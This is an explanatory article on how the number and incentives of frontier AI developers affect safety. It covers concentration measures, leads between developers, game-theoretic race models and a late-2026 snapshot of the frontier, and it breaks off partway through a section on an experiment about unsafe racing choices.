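# Concentrated versus distributed AI development: how the number and incentives of developers affect safety

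## What it means for AI development to be concentrated or distributed

Concentration in AI development is the degree to which a few organisations build the most capable systems or control some input needed to build them. Distribution is the opposite. The relevant organisations are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, likewise takes frontier AI to mean the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Because this standard is relative, a company can drop out of the group without its models getting any worse.

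This matters for safety because several of these companies hope to build AI that surpasses people at most work. A safe transition to such AI is one in which there is no catastrophe, people don't lose control of the AI, and no small group uses it to seize power. The number of organisations building it may change the likelihood of each of these dangers. A developer with no rivals is under no competitive pressure to hurry, but nobody is well placed to check it.

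### Where concentration can occur

Most people use "concentration" to mean how few companies train frontier models. Other things can be concentrated or distributed independently of that number. The most tangible is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. CNAS divides the industry into three layers, which are infrastructure (chips, data centres and cloud platforms), foundation models (trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks), and the applications built on them. It finds meaningful concentration in the first two, and warns that companies spanning several layers and circular financing deals among the main players may make it worse. Concentration can differ between layers. If ten developers rented compute from two cloud companies, ownership of compute would be far more concentrated than model training.

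Skilled people are another input, and they take their know-how with them when they change employers. Safety research, which examines whether a model is dangerous and how to make it less so, can be done inside or outside the companies or other organizations that develop AI. Even if there were only one developer, there could be fifty independent safety groups, provided the developer gave them access to its models.

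Control over how people use AI systems can also be concentrated or distributed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone may use it. Organisations that want Mythos for work in those fields have to apply, and Anthropic decides who gets access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters and so cannot make this decision, because anyone with enough compute can run and alter the model. Training can therefore be concentrated in a single developer while use is spread across thousands of users.

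### Counting developers

A plain count puts a company with 40 per cent of frontier activity on a level with a company that has 1 per cent. The effective number of developers corrects for size. Take each developer's share *s*, square it, add up the squares and divide one by the total:

*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

For four developers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the squared shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. They add up to 0.30, and 1/0.30 is about 3.3, so the four unequal developers are equivalent to about 3.3 equal ones. If all *n* developers are the same size, each share is 1/*n*, the squared shares add up to 1/*n*, and the formula gives *n*.

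Economists who study competition call the sum of the squared shares the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. If the shares are shares of chips, the index is the probability that two chips picked at random belong to the same developer.

If the two largest companies in this example merge, the shares become 70, 20 and 10 per cent and the effective number falls to 1.9. If instead the smallest company splits into ten companies of 1 per cent each, there are thirteen developers, but the effective number rises only from 3.3 to 3.4. Giving small companies so little weight is appropriate for questions of market power, but it is a serious fault where a single developer can do the damage alone. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful act to become more likely as more parties can each take it on their own judgement. A company with 1 per cent of the chips may add as much to that danger as a larger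 one, so the plain count of developers is probably the better guide to it.

The formula also leaves out most of what one would want to know about the developers. Two companies with equal compute give an effective number of 2 whether they are equally advanced or one is a year ahead. A company under pressure to show revenue, a military laboratory and a charity with a safety mission all count the same, although they would probably behave very differently with the same model. The formula doesn't reflect ownership or regulation either. Five companies with one dominant shareholder, or under one licensing authority, still count as five, even if a single decision could stop all of them.

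### Structure, speed and the lead

Debate about AI risk often focuses on how fast capabilities grow. The central claim here is that the structure of development (how many developers there are, how far apart they are, and what incentives they have) matters as much to safety. This structure can vary even when speed is the same. For example, two worlds could reach the same capability in the same year, one with a single developer two years ahead of everyone else and the other with five developers within three months of each other.

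Progress is equally fast in both worlds. But the developer with the two-year lead can build its system, spend eighteen months testing it and fixing the problems it finds, and still release it six months before its nearest rival catches up. If a developer in the crowded world paused for eighteen months, all four of its rivals would have had the capability for at least fifteen months by the time it resumed. A lead, in this sense, is the time between when the leader reaches a capability and when its nearest rival does, and it limits how long the leader can spend on safety and still be first.

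The number of developers loosely affects the length of the lead. Suppose each developer's arrival date is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 24-month window. The average gap between the first arrival and the second is then 24/(*n* + 1) months, which is eight months for two developers, four for five, and a little over two for ten. Real developers hire from one another and copy one another's methods, which would bring their arrivals closer together than in this random model. However, a very well-funded newcomer could get far ahead of the others and lengthen the lead, so adding a developer does not always shorten it.

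How much the gap matters depends on how much a developer loses by arriving second. A race is a contest in which arriving earlier brings a larger reward, so time spent on safety is a competitive disadvantage. Its decisiveness is how strongly a small lead changes who gets the reward. If customers spread their spending over several good models, a developer that is a month late loses perhaps a month of sales. If the first system of some kind would let its owner take nearly the whole market, or outdo every other state's military, a developer that is a month late could lose almost everything. A developer with a three-month lead can therefore comfortably use some of it for safety work in the first case, but hardly any in the second.

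The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. At a steady hazard of 2 per cent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within five years is just under 10 per cent; at 1 per cent a year, it is just under 5 per cent. The speed of AI development mostly determines when the dangerous years begin, but its structure can change the hazard during those years, because it affects how much care developers can take and whose losses they count. The hazard externality is the part of the danger a developer creates that falls on others, and that the developer therefore leaves out of its decisions. Even a developer with no rivals would leave out some of the danger it creates for others.

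Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note, applies the argument about leads at the level of countries. The larger the United States' lead over China, the weaker its incentive to race, so faster American progress now could allow slower progress later. The authors think the extra time would be most valuable after AI reaches human level and before it far surpasses that level.

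They also give reasons to doubt that an apparent lead provides time a developer can use. A rival that steals a model's parameters closes much of the gap at once. And a project that a government sets up to beat China may find it politically harder to stop at the decisive moment, even with a longer lead. The second point seems to me too narrow if it applies only to governments, since a company that has promised its investors dominance could be in much the same position. Whether a developer uses its lead to wait depends on its aims.

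Outside the thought experiment, structure and speed are also partly linked. Pooling the compute of several companies would probably speed up the work, as Forethought notes, while the bureaucracy of a large project would slow it down. Any actual proposal to change the number of developers is therefore likely to change when advanced AI arrives, as well as the gaps between developers.

### From Bostrom to the debate of 2026

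Much of the current framing of this question comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) considered whether one project might get far enough ahead to shape the future alone, or whether several would arrive close together, and what each outcome would mean for safety. The institute he directed at Oxford had already published *Racing to the precipice* (2013), a mathematical model in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them could raise the danger. Its authors were surprised to find that better information about how capable each team was could also raise it.

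Bostrom's article "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017) applied the argument to publishing. He concluded that sharing code and scientific results seemed mostly beneficial in the short run, but that it could also make the competition closer around the time advanced AI arrives, leaving the winner unable to use any safety method that causes delay. Sharing safety techniques did not have this drawback.

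These earlier works treated developers largely as abstractions. In 2024, Forethought considered a possible merger of existing companies and tentatively judged against it for fear of concentrated power. In May 2026, CNAS described risks in both concentrated and decentralised markets. A provider that becomes too big to fail could weaken the government's leverage, while a decentralised market may make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to agree on good safety practice. CNAS also criticised security experts for treating commercial pressure almost entirely as a reason to cut corners before a release, when it also affects safety in other ways, such as through how much safety different kinds of customer demand.

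According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has published a second part of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which sets out five elements he wants in AI legislation and the steps Anthropic has taken on its own. The essay thus covers both a common rule, which is a limit on development that binds every frontier developer at once, and unilateral restraint, in which one developer slows down or adds safeguards while its rivals remain free not to. Unilateral restraint uses up that developer's lead.

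### The frontier in late 2026

Three American companies lead AI development. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from all three: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Their rankings changed within a week. Souissi's *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (2026) put Google first on 10 November, with 60 points on the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, one point ahead of Anthropic. A week later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, which still had 60 points. Some of this change was due to timing, since Anthropic had released its new model only the day before Souissi's ranking came out.

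The usual measure for comparing models over a longer period is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model and is produced by the research institute Epoch AI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of its current flagship, and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a two-point lead corresponds to about seven weeks of progress. The order also depends on the subject, as Anthropic's model led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

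Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in the United States rank behind these three, as does a larger group in China that includes Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent and Xiaomi. Mistral, in France, is the best-known European developer. Epoch AI found that every model to reach the top of its index since 2023 came from the United States. The table lists Epoch's scores for models from the first half of 2026 alongside rankings on Arena, a platform where users vote between anonymous answers. The rankings are for 23 to 29 November and come from *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly chart from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

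| Developer | Country | Epoch score, model of early to mid-2026 | Best place on Arena's overall list, late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | below 10th |
| Anthropic | United States | 161.0 (Claude Fable 5) | 5th |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 155.1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1st |
| Meta | United States | 154.6 (Muse Spark) | 4th |
| Alibaba | China | 153.2 (Qwen3.7-Max) | 26th |
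| Z.ai | China | 152.7 (GLM-5.2) | below 10th |
| Moonshot | China | 151.4 (Kimi K2.6) | 22nd |
| DeepSeek | China | 149.7 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | below 10th |
| xAI | United States | 148.9 (Grok 4.3 Beta) | below 10th |

Arena's lists allow a rough estimate of the effective number of developers. Anthropic has six of the top ten places on the overall list, Google three and Meta one, which works out at 2.2 effective developers. On the web development list in the same week, OpenAI has four of the top ten places, Anthropic three, Google two and Alibaba one. These are the same shares as in the worked example above, so the effective number is 3.3. Places in a top ten are a poor proxy for any kind of share, since a company can fill several with versions of one model. Still, the two lists give quite different effective numbers and include different companies, depending on what users were voting on.

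The lead has changed often. GPT-4 held the top of Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, Epoch counts 17 leading models. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days. Epoch counts any higher score, however small, as a change in the lead. By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were 0.3 points apart, with margins of error of several points on either side. Epoch says several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes.

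The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described the finding as the lead having "changed hands 17 times" and took it as a sign of much fiercer competition. That overstates the turnover between companies, because the 17 are models, and developers often replace their own. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI held the lead for more than six months. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook its o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro then overtook GPT-5. Globaia, a dashboard that draws on Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between laboratories over the longer period from March 2023 to November 2026, which is still an average of one every three or four months. A long time in front also doesn't prove that a developer is far ahead, which is what matters for safety, because a rival could be only two weeks behind throughout a half-year lead.

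How much time the leader has therefore depends on who counts as a rival. The leading American companies are weeks or a few months apart, much like those in the crowded world of the thought experiment. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch also estimates that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored just below the level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached six months earlier. An American company that paused alone would have only until the next American company caught up, but if all of them paused together under a common rule, they would have closer to seven months before Chinese developers did.

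All of these figures concern models that outsiders can test. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of unknown software vulnerabilities and, as CNAS recounts, withheld it from public release. Epoch's data include an early version of that model but no score for it. Any developer may have a stronger model in-house than the ones it sells, and its rivals can only guess how much stronger, so the leading company does not know precisely how many months ahead it is.

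## How the number of competitors changes the incentive to work on safety

A developer with a lead has time for safety work but may not use it that way. Economists and political scientists have studied this choice with game theory, a method for working out what each party would do if it pursued its own interests and expected the others to do the same. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its choice alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. For example, two developers may both prefer a slow, careful race to a fast, careless one but still end up in the fast one, because neither would gain by being careful alone.

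In some models, every extra competitor weakens the incentive to work on safety, but in others, adding a third or tenth competitor makes everyone slightly more careful. The results differ because of a few assumptions, which are easiest to see in small worked cases.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, has the simplest set-up. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum *µ*. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's precautions then affect the outcome. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

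Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it succeeds, and at *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions raises a team's score by at most 1, so differences in skill usually decide the race if the maximum skill, *µ*, is 5, while cutting corners usually decides it if *µ* is 0.1.

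Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.3. The follower can beat that by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, which gives it a nearly 0.3 chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 0.5 chance of a success worth 0.5 to it, for an expected value of 0.25. So the follower prefers to cut its precautions and win.

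The leader therefore has to be less careful. At a safety level of 0.4 its score is 0.4, and the follower would have to reduce its own safety level below 0.2 to win. Winning that way is worth slightly less than 0.2 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The follower has no reason to overtake, so the leader stays at 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The follower never wins, but its presence lowers the leader's safety level from 1 to 0.4.

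The same reasoning works for any gap Δ between the two capabilities. Overtaking is worthwhile when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without giving its rival a reason to overtake, or total safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. In the example, a gap of 0.5 would have made the race completely safe. With enmity at 1 instead of 0.5, the leader's safety level would have been 0.2 and the chance of disaster 80 per cent.

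Extra teams matter here only because they narrow the gap between the best team and the second-best. With *n* teams, that gap averages *µ*/(*n* + 1), the same pattern as in the earlier example of arrival dates within a 24-month window. Averaged over all possible capabilities, with *µ* = 1 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent with two teams, 53 per cent with three and 67 per cent with five. Two teams at enmity 1 also have a 67 per cent chance of disaster, so halving their enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk as much as going from five teams to two at enmity 0.5.

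The paper also covers two situations in which teams know less. In one, a team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In the other, it knows neither, which the paper describes as close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The table gives the chance of disaster at enmity 0.5, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What teams know | *µ* = 1, two teams | *µ* = 1, five teams | *µ* = 5, two teams | *µ* = 5, five teams |
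|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Extra teams lower the danger in one case. When teams know only their own capability and *µ* is 5, five teams are safer than two. With *n* teams and enmity *e*, a team of capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to the maximum of 1, so more rivals make a team of any given capability less careful. But more teams also make it likelier that the winner is very capable, and a very capable team can take precautions and still win. A disaster requires a winner of low capability, so every team must have low capability, which is much less likely with five teams than with two. At enmity 0.5, the benefit outweighs the harm when *µ* is above about 3.8.

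This exception has little practical use. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman point out that anyone who split up a team to exploit it would have to make sure the new teams didn't remember each other's capabilities. They consider merging teams the most helpful way to change the number of teams.

The table also qualifies the paper's best-known finding, that knowing more makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as teams that know more. But when *µ* is 1, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, because some of them discover that the gap is wide and stop competing. When *µ* is 5, teams that know only their own capability are safer.

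### What rivals know about each other

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They describe two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, with capability, safety and enmity defined as before. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

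exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a score advantage of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if *m* is 6, and almost always if *m* is 60. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into *Racing to the precipice*.

More decisive races, in which luck matters less, are generally more dangerous because giving up a precaution raises a state's chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for states that don't know their rival's capability. For states that do know it, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than one decided almost entirely by luck.

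Decisiveness also determines whether knowing each other's capabilities helps rivals. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply when they learn they are close. In the plotted example, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, knowing the rival's capabilities makes the race safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. An earlier version of the work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, therefore limits the 2013 warning about shared information to highly decisive races.

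Even there, knowing each other's capability can do very little harm. At the settings of the plotted example, the 2013 formulas for a completely decisive race give about a 49 per cent chance of disaster whether or not the two states have this knowledge. It does much more harm when skill matters more. With *µ* at 5 and the same enmity, it raises the chance of disaster from about 5 to 17 per cent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with historical examples. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States knew it was only slightly behind. It gave priority to its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months after Sputnik. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals, who didn't know how far behind they were, did not respond with a race. During the missile race of the 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed the Soviet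 Union had a large lead, and the United States had built over 1,000 missiles by 1965. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up.

The four cases fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because they were chosen to illustrate it. They also mostly show how fast states built things. A hurried satellite launch did not endanger the whole world, so Sputnik is not evidence that close rivals accept a greater chance of a shared disaster.

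Their account of the atomic bomb is more relevant. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast when it would have a bomb. Funding grew enormously, and the project later went ahead with its first test although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. As the model predicts, caution declined as the route to a weapon became more certain, though the war had also become more urgent for the United States by then.

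The leading AI developers publish benchmark results and are weeks or a few months apart, so they resemble close rivals who know that they are close. How dangerous this is depends on how much a small lead is worth. If it is worth little, seeing rivals' scores does little harm.

### When the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone

Both of these models assume that a careless team that loses the race harms nobody, which would be a strange assumption if several developers had powerful systems running at once. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes the opposite. Each of *N* players chooses how loosely to restrict its version of a technology. For AI, this looseness, *x*, could mean how much a system may do without human approval. A catastrophe occurs if any player's looseness reaches an unknown threshold, so the loosest player's choice alone determines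 the probability of catastrophe for everyone.

If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and each player's chance of winning is its *x*^α divided by the sum of every player's *x*^α. The exponent α measures decisiveness in this model. When α is near 0, all players have almost the same chance of winning, and when α is very high, the player with the largest *x* nearly always wins. A catastrophe is worth −1 to every player, losing is worth 0, and winning is worth π, which may differ between players. Polborn compares a player with π = 0 to Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, who wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity.

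A player that is stricter than its loosest rival can raise its chance of winning by removing some restrictions, without changing the danger, which the rival already determines. It therefore always loosens until it matches that rival. In equilibrium, all players are equally loose, even those that care very little about winning. Whether they loosen further depends on the player with the highest π, since that player has the most to gain from doing so.

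For a shared level of looseness to last, this most eager player must not gain from loosening a little more. That requires

(*N* − 1)/*N*² · απ/(1 + π/*N*) ≤ ε

The left side is the temptation to loosen. If one of *N* equal players becomes 1 per cent looser, its chance of winning rises by about α(*N* − 1)/*N*² percentage points. Multiplying this increase by the prize, π, gives the player's expected gain. The gain is then divided by what the player would lose in a catastrophe, which is 1 plus its expected prize of π/*N*. On the right, ε is the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when looseness increases by 1 per cent. If that increase lowers the chance of survival from 60 to 58.8 per cent, a fall of 2 per cent, ε is 2. When the temptation is high, the players stop loosening only when loosening further would be very dangerous.

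With one player the temptation is zero, because that player wins anyway. The table covers two or more players, with α = 1.

| Players | π = 0.5 | π = 1 | π = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.167 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.073 | 0.133 | 0.229 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.082 | 0.150 |

At π = 0.5, two is the worst possible number of competitors. With more competitors, a player gains less from loosening its safety precautions, because a small improvement is less likely to make it the winner. A player that dies in a catastrophe still loses just as much, whether one other player dies with it or nine. This differs from most harms that fall on others, such as pollution, where a factory suffers a smaller share of the damage when more people share the lake and so has less reason to stop.

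The expected prize shrinks as players join, so each has slightly less to lose from a catastrophe. This effect grows with π. Going from *N* to *N* + 1 players leaves the temptation unchanged when π equals *N*² − *N* − 1, so two and three players are equally bad at π = 1, three is the worst number for π between 1 and 5, and four is the worst between 5 and 11. Polborn considers values above 1 implausible. A player with π = 1 would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and a coin toss between the prize and catastrophe, and almost anyone would refuse that bet.

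Adding players reduces the chance of catastrophe only modestly. In a version of the model where danger rises linearly with looseness, the chance at π = 0.5 and α = 1 is 9.1 per cent with two players, 8.7 with three and 6.8 with five. Decisiveness (α) has a much larger effect. With the settings of Polborn's own example, where π = 0.1, raising α from 3 to 30 increases the chance of catastrophe from about 7 to 42 per cent with two players and from about 4 to 32 per cent with five. If α is high enough, every player drops all restrictions, regardless of how many players there are.

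Polborn's result also depends on newcomers being no more eager than the players already there. Suppose there are two players with π = 0.5 and a third joins with π = 1. The temptation rises from 0.100 to 0.167. If two more cautious players then join, it falls to 0.133, which is still higher than it was with two players. A larger group is also more likely to include someone reckless. If each player's π were a random number between 0 and 1, the highest would average 0.67 among two players and 0.75 among three. The corresponding temptations are 0.125 and 0.133, so three players would be worse than two, although ten would still be better than either.

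The players also may not settle on the safest level available to them. Dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium, because being strict is pointless once someone else has dropped theirs. Polborn relies on an argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that players in this kind of game tend to settle on the best equilibrium, and notes that they would reach it if they chose one after another. This seems optimistic for ten developers choosing in private.

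### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Polborn's model, imposing restrictions takes no resources, whereas real safety work uses researchers and compute that could have gone into making an AI system more capable. A later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), centres on this trade-off. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom".

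They find that splitting an industry into more firms increases both its total speed and the risk of doom once AGI arrives, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. Each firm puts a larger share of its budget into speed because it has more rivals to beat. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an industry has 100 units of resources. Two firms with 50 units each might spend 60 per cent on speed, which leaves each with 20 units for safety. If ten firms with 10 units each spend 80 per cent on speed, the industry's total spending on speed rises from 60 to 80 units, and each firm has only 2 units left for safety. If each firm has to do safety work separately for its own model, the winning firm will have done a tenth as much of it as in the two-firm case.

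The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that does so. Firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained in an account of the research by the university's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

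Racing can be rational even when a firm expects a loss. Suppose the chance of doom is 60 per cent whoever wins. Doom is worth −1 to both firms, and avoiding it is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. The expected value is then −0.2 for the winner and −0.6 for a firm that loses or leaves the race to its rival. A firm with an even chance of winning can expect −0.4 from racing, which is better than leaving. Both firms therefore race, although both would be better off at 0 if nobody built the technology. The same behaviour appears in other models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for conditions under which competitors invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss.

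The effect of giving every firm more resources also depends on the critical number. AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk of doom on arrival falls if the number of firms is below the critical number and rises if it is above. This is probably because a firm with something to gain from AGI wants to protect that gain and spends part of the extra resources on safety. When there are too many firms, winning has a negative expected value, and a firm races mainly because a rival's victory would be worse for it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the best policy could be to limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain. A subsidy or a tax on resources could therefore help or harm depending on the number of firms, and nobody knows the critical number for the real industry.

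### Why the models disagree

Polborn wrote one of these models and co-wrote another, and the two give opposite answers about adding competitors. The explanation is in the assumptions.

Suppose a developer considers cutting its precautions slightly. In *Racing to the precipice*, when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, the cut raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The cut does harm only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. With ten teams, the expected harm is a fifth of what it is with two, while the gain is the same, so teams become less careful as their number grows. In Polborn's model, the cut raises the danger whether or not the player wins, so adding players hardly reduces the expected harm. It does reduce the gain, which at a given α is about a third as large with ten players as with two.

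Much of the disagreement is therefore about whose precautions count. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider an intermediate case in an extension of their model, where the loser's precautions also count because both sides may run risky tests before the race ends. Overall safety is then a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. If the two levels have equal weight, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each state's safety level is 45 per cent lower than when only the winner's counts (unless it was already at the maximum). Safety falls because each state bears the full loss of speed from its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

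The effect of adding competitors also depends on whether developers share the same source of danger. In Polborn's model, all developers face the same unknown limit, so a second developer at the same level of looseness adds no risk. If each developer's system could instead fail independently, five developers that each had a 6.8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe would together have a chance of about 30 per cent. The conclusion that a larger field is safer would then probably not hold.

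The models also differ in what a new competitor brings. In *Racing to the precipice*, each new team adds its own capability, which is why extra teams can raise the quality of the winner. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' fragmentation result, the industry's resources are fixed, so more firms means smaller firms. This fits a company splitting in two, or a newcomer buying chips that an established developer would otherwise have bought. It fits less well when a newcomer brings money and people that the industry would not otherwise have had.

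| Model | What determines the danger | How being ahead pays | What an extra competitor brings | Effect on danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Racing to the precipice* | The winner's precautions | The highest score always wins | Its own capability | Usually raises it; can lower it if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot |
| Polborn | The least careful player's restrictions | The strongest is likelier to win, by an amount that depends on α | A rival no more eager than the most eager one already there | From one to two, raises it; after that, lowers it slightly if π is below 1 |
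| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | What firms leave for safety | Speed improves the chance of being first | Nothing new, as total resources are fixed | Raises it |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The winner's precautions, or both sides' in an extension | The leader is likelier to win, by an amount that depends on *m* | Not studied, as there are always two states | Not studied |

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that adding companies makes each one race harder if the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on their number. In the same model, companies may slow down as their number grows if each brings its own hazard, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Other papers don't examine the number of competitors. For example, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when two firms would keep pace with safety instead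 of racing ahead of it.

The models agree more about the effect of decisiveness than about the effect of the number of competitors. Greater decisiveness raises the danger in Polborn's model and, in most cases, in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Going from three competitors to two lowers the chance of disaster from 53 to 42 per cent in the public version of *Racing to the precipice*, with *µ* at 1 and enmity at 0.5, but raises it from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent in the Polborn example with π at 0.5. These percentages come from invented settings and are not forecasts, but they suggest that having fewer competitors can reduce the danger a lot and, where it increases the danger, probably does so only slightly. In both models, going from two competitors to one entirely removes the incentive to cut corners.

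The assumptions that fit AI development may change as it advances. Today several companies sell models of similar strength, and a badly protected model from any of them could do damage, so the precautions of companies behind the leader matter too. If the first system to surpass people at most work gave its owner a lasting advantage, the winner's precautions would matter most and even a small lead would be very valuable. An additional close rival would do the most harm under those conditions.

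## Evidence on whether competition lowers safety

The game-theory models assume that developers choose whatever benefits them most. People under competitive pressure may be more careful or more reckless than these models predict. Other evidence comes from an experiment, role-playing exercises about AI races, expert estimates and the conduct of AI companies. All of it is indirect, because researchers can't repeat the arrival of advanced AI with different numbers of developers and compare the results.

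### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and told each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

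Players also earned points each round. If both chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A player therefore earned 1.4 points more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival did.

Choosing Unsafe risked a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a 60 per cent maximum, someone who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of a setback. Only winners and tied players faced this risk. After each round, players saw their rival's move, points, accumulated risk and position.

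Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions in advance, which stops researchers from choosing their hypotheses after seeing the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent.

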